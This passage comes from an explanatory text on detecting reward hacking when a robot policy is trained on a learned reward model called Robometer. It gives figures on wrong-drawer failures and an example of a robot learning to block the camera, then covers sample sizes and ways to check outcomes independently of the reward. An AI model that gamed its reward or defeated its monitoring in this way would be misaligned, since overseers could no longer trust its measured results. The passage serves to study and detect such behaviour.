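Tests before training cover only behaviour already present in the initial policy or the recordings. The policy can develop new behaviour during training, so *CriticHack* recommends measuring outcomes independently of the reward. The engineer could pause training at fixed intervals, run the policy from the same set of starting positions each time, and have a person or a separate sensor check the results.

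The learned reward's own curve is a poor way to detect an inherited artifact. In the experiment with the second drawer policy, training on Robometer raised the average Robometer score by 0.061, and training on true completion raised it by 0.056. The curves would have looked almost the same, but wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points with Robometer training and fell by 1.6 points with true-completion training.

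The engineer needs to count each type of failure separately, and also count suspicious behaviour in successful attempts. In the first drawer experiment, Robometer training raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 15.7 points. The share counted as wrong-object failures rose by only 10.9 points, because it left out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. In her own case, she would count how often the card ends up under the lamp, whether or not the robot inserts it.

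Detecting a small increase takes many attempts. With separate samples before and after training, about 100 labelled attempts in each would be just enough to tell a rise from 14% to 25% apart from chance. A rise from 17% to 20%, as with the second drawer policy, would take more than 800 in each. If outcomes depend strongly on the starting position, fewer attempts are enough when both samples use the same starting positions.

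If she can label only a few attempts, she should pick those with the highest rewards, much as Singh and colleagues did with images. In the experiments that began with the second drawer policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of language models, notes that comparing the average learned reward with the average from a trusted reference model can miss differences among high-reward outputs, which influence training more. The study instead compares the full distributions of the two rewards every 300 training steps, after putting them on a common scale. Because high-scoring attempts are a biased sample, she still needs a random sample to estimate how common each failure is.

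The labels can also show when the reward model needs retraining. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a language model's reward at intervals on its original data, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels. The method requires knowing how likely the original policy was to produce each example, which is rarely possible for human demonstrations. Reweighting also can't correct errors on behaviour that is missing from the original data. If the robot has learned to block the camera and no recording shows this, someone has to label new attempts.
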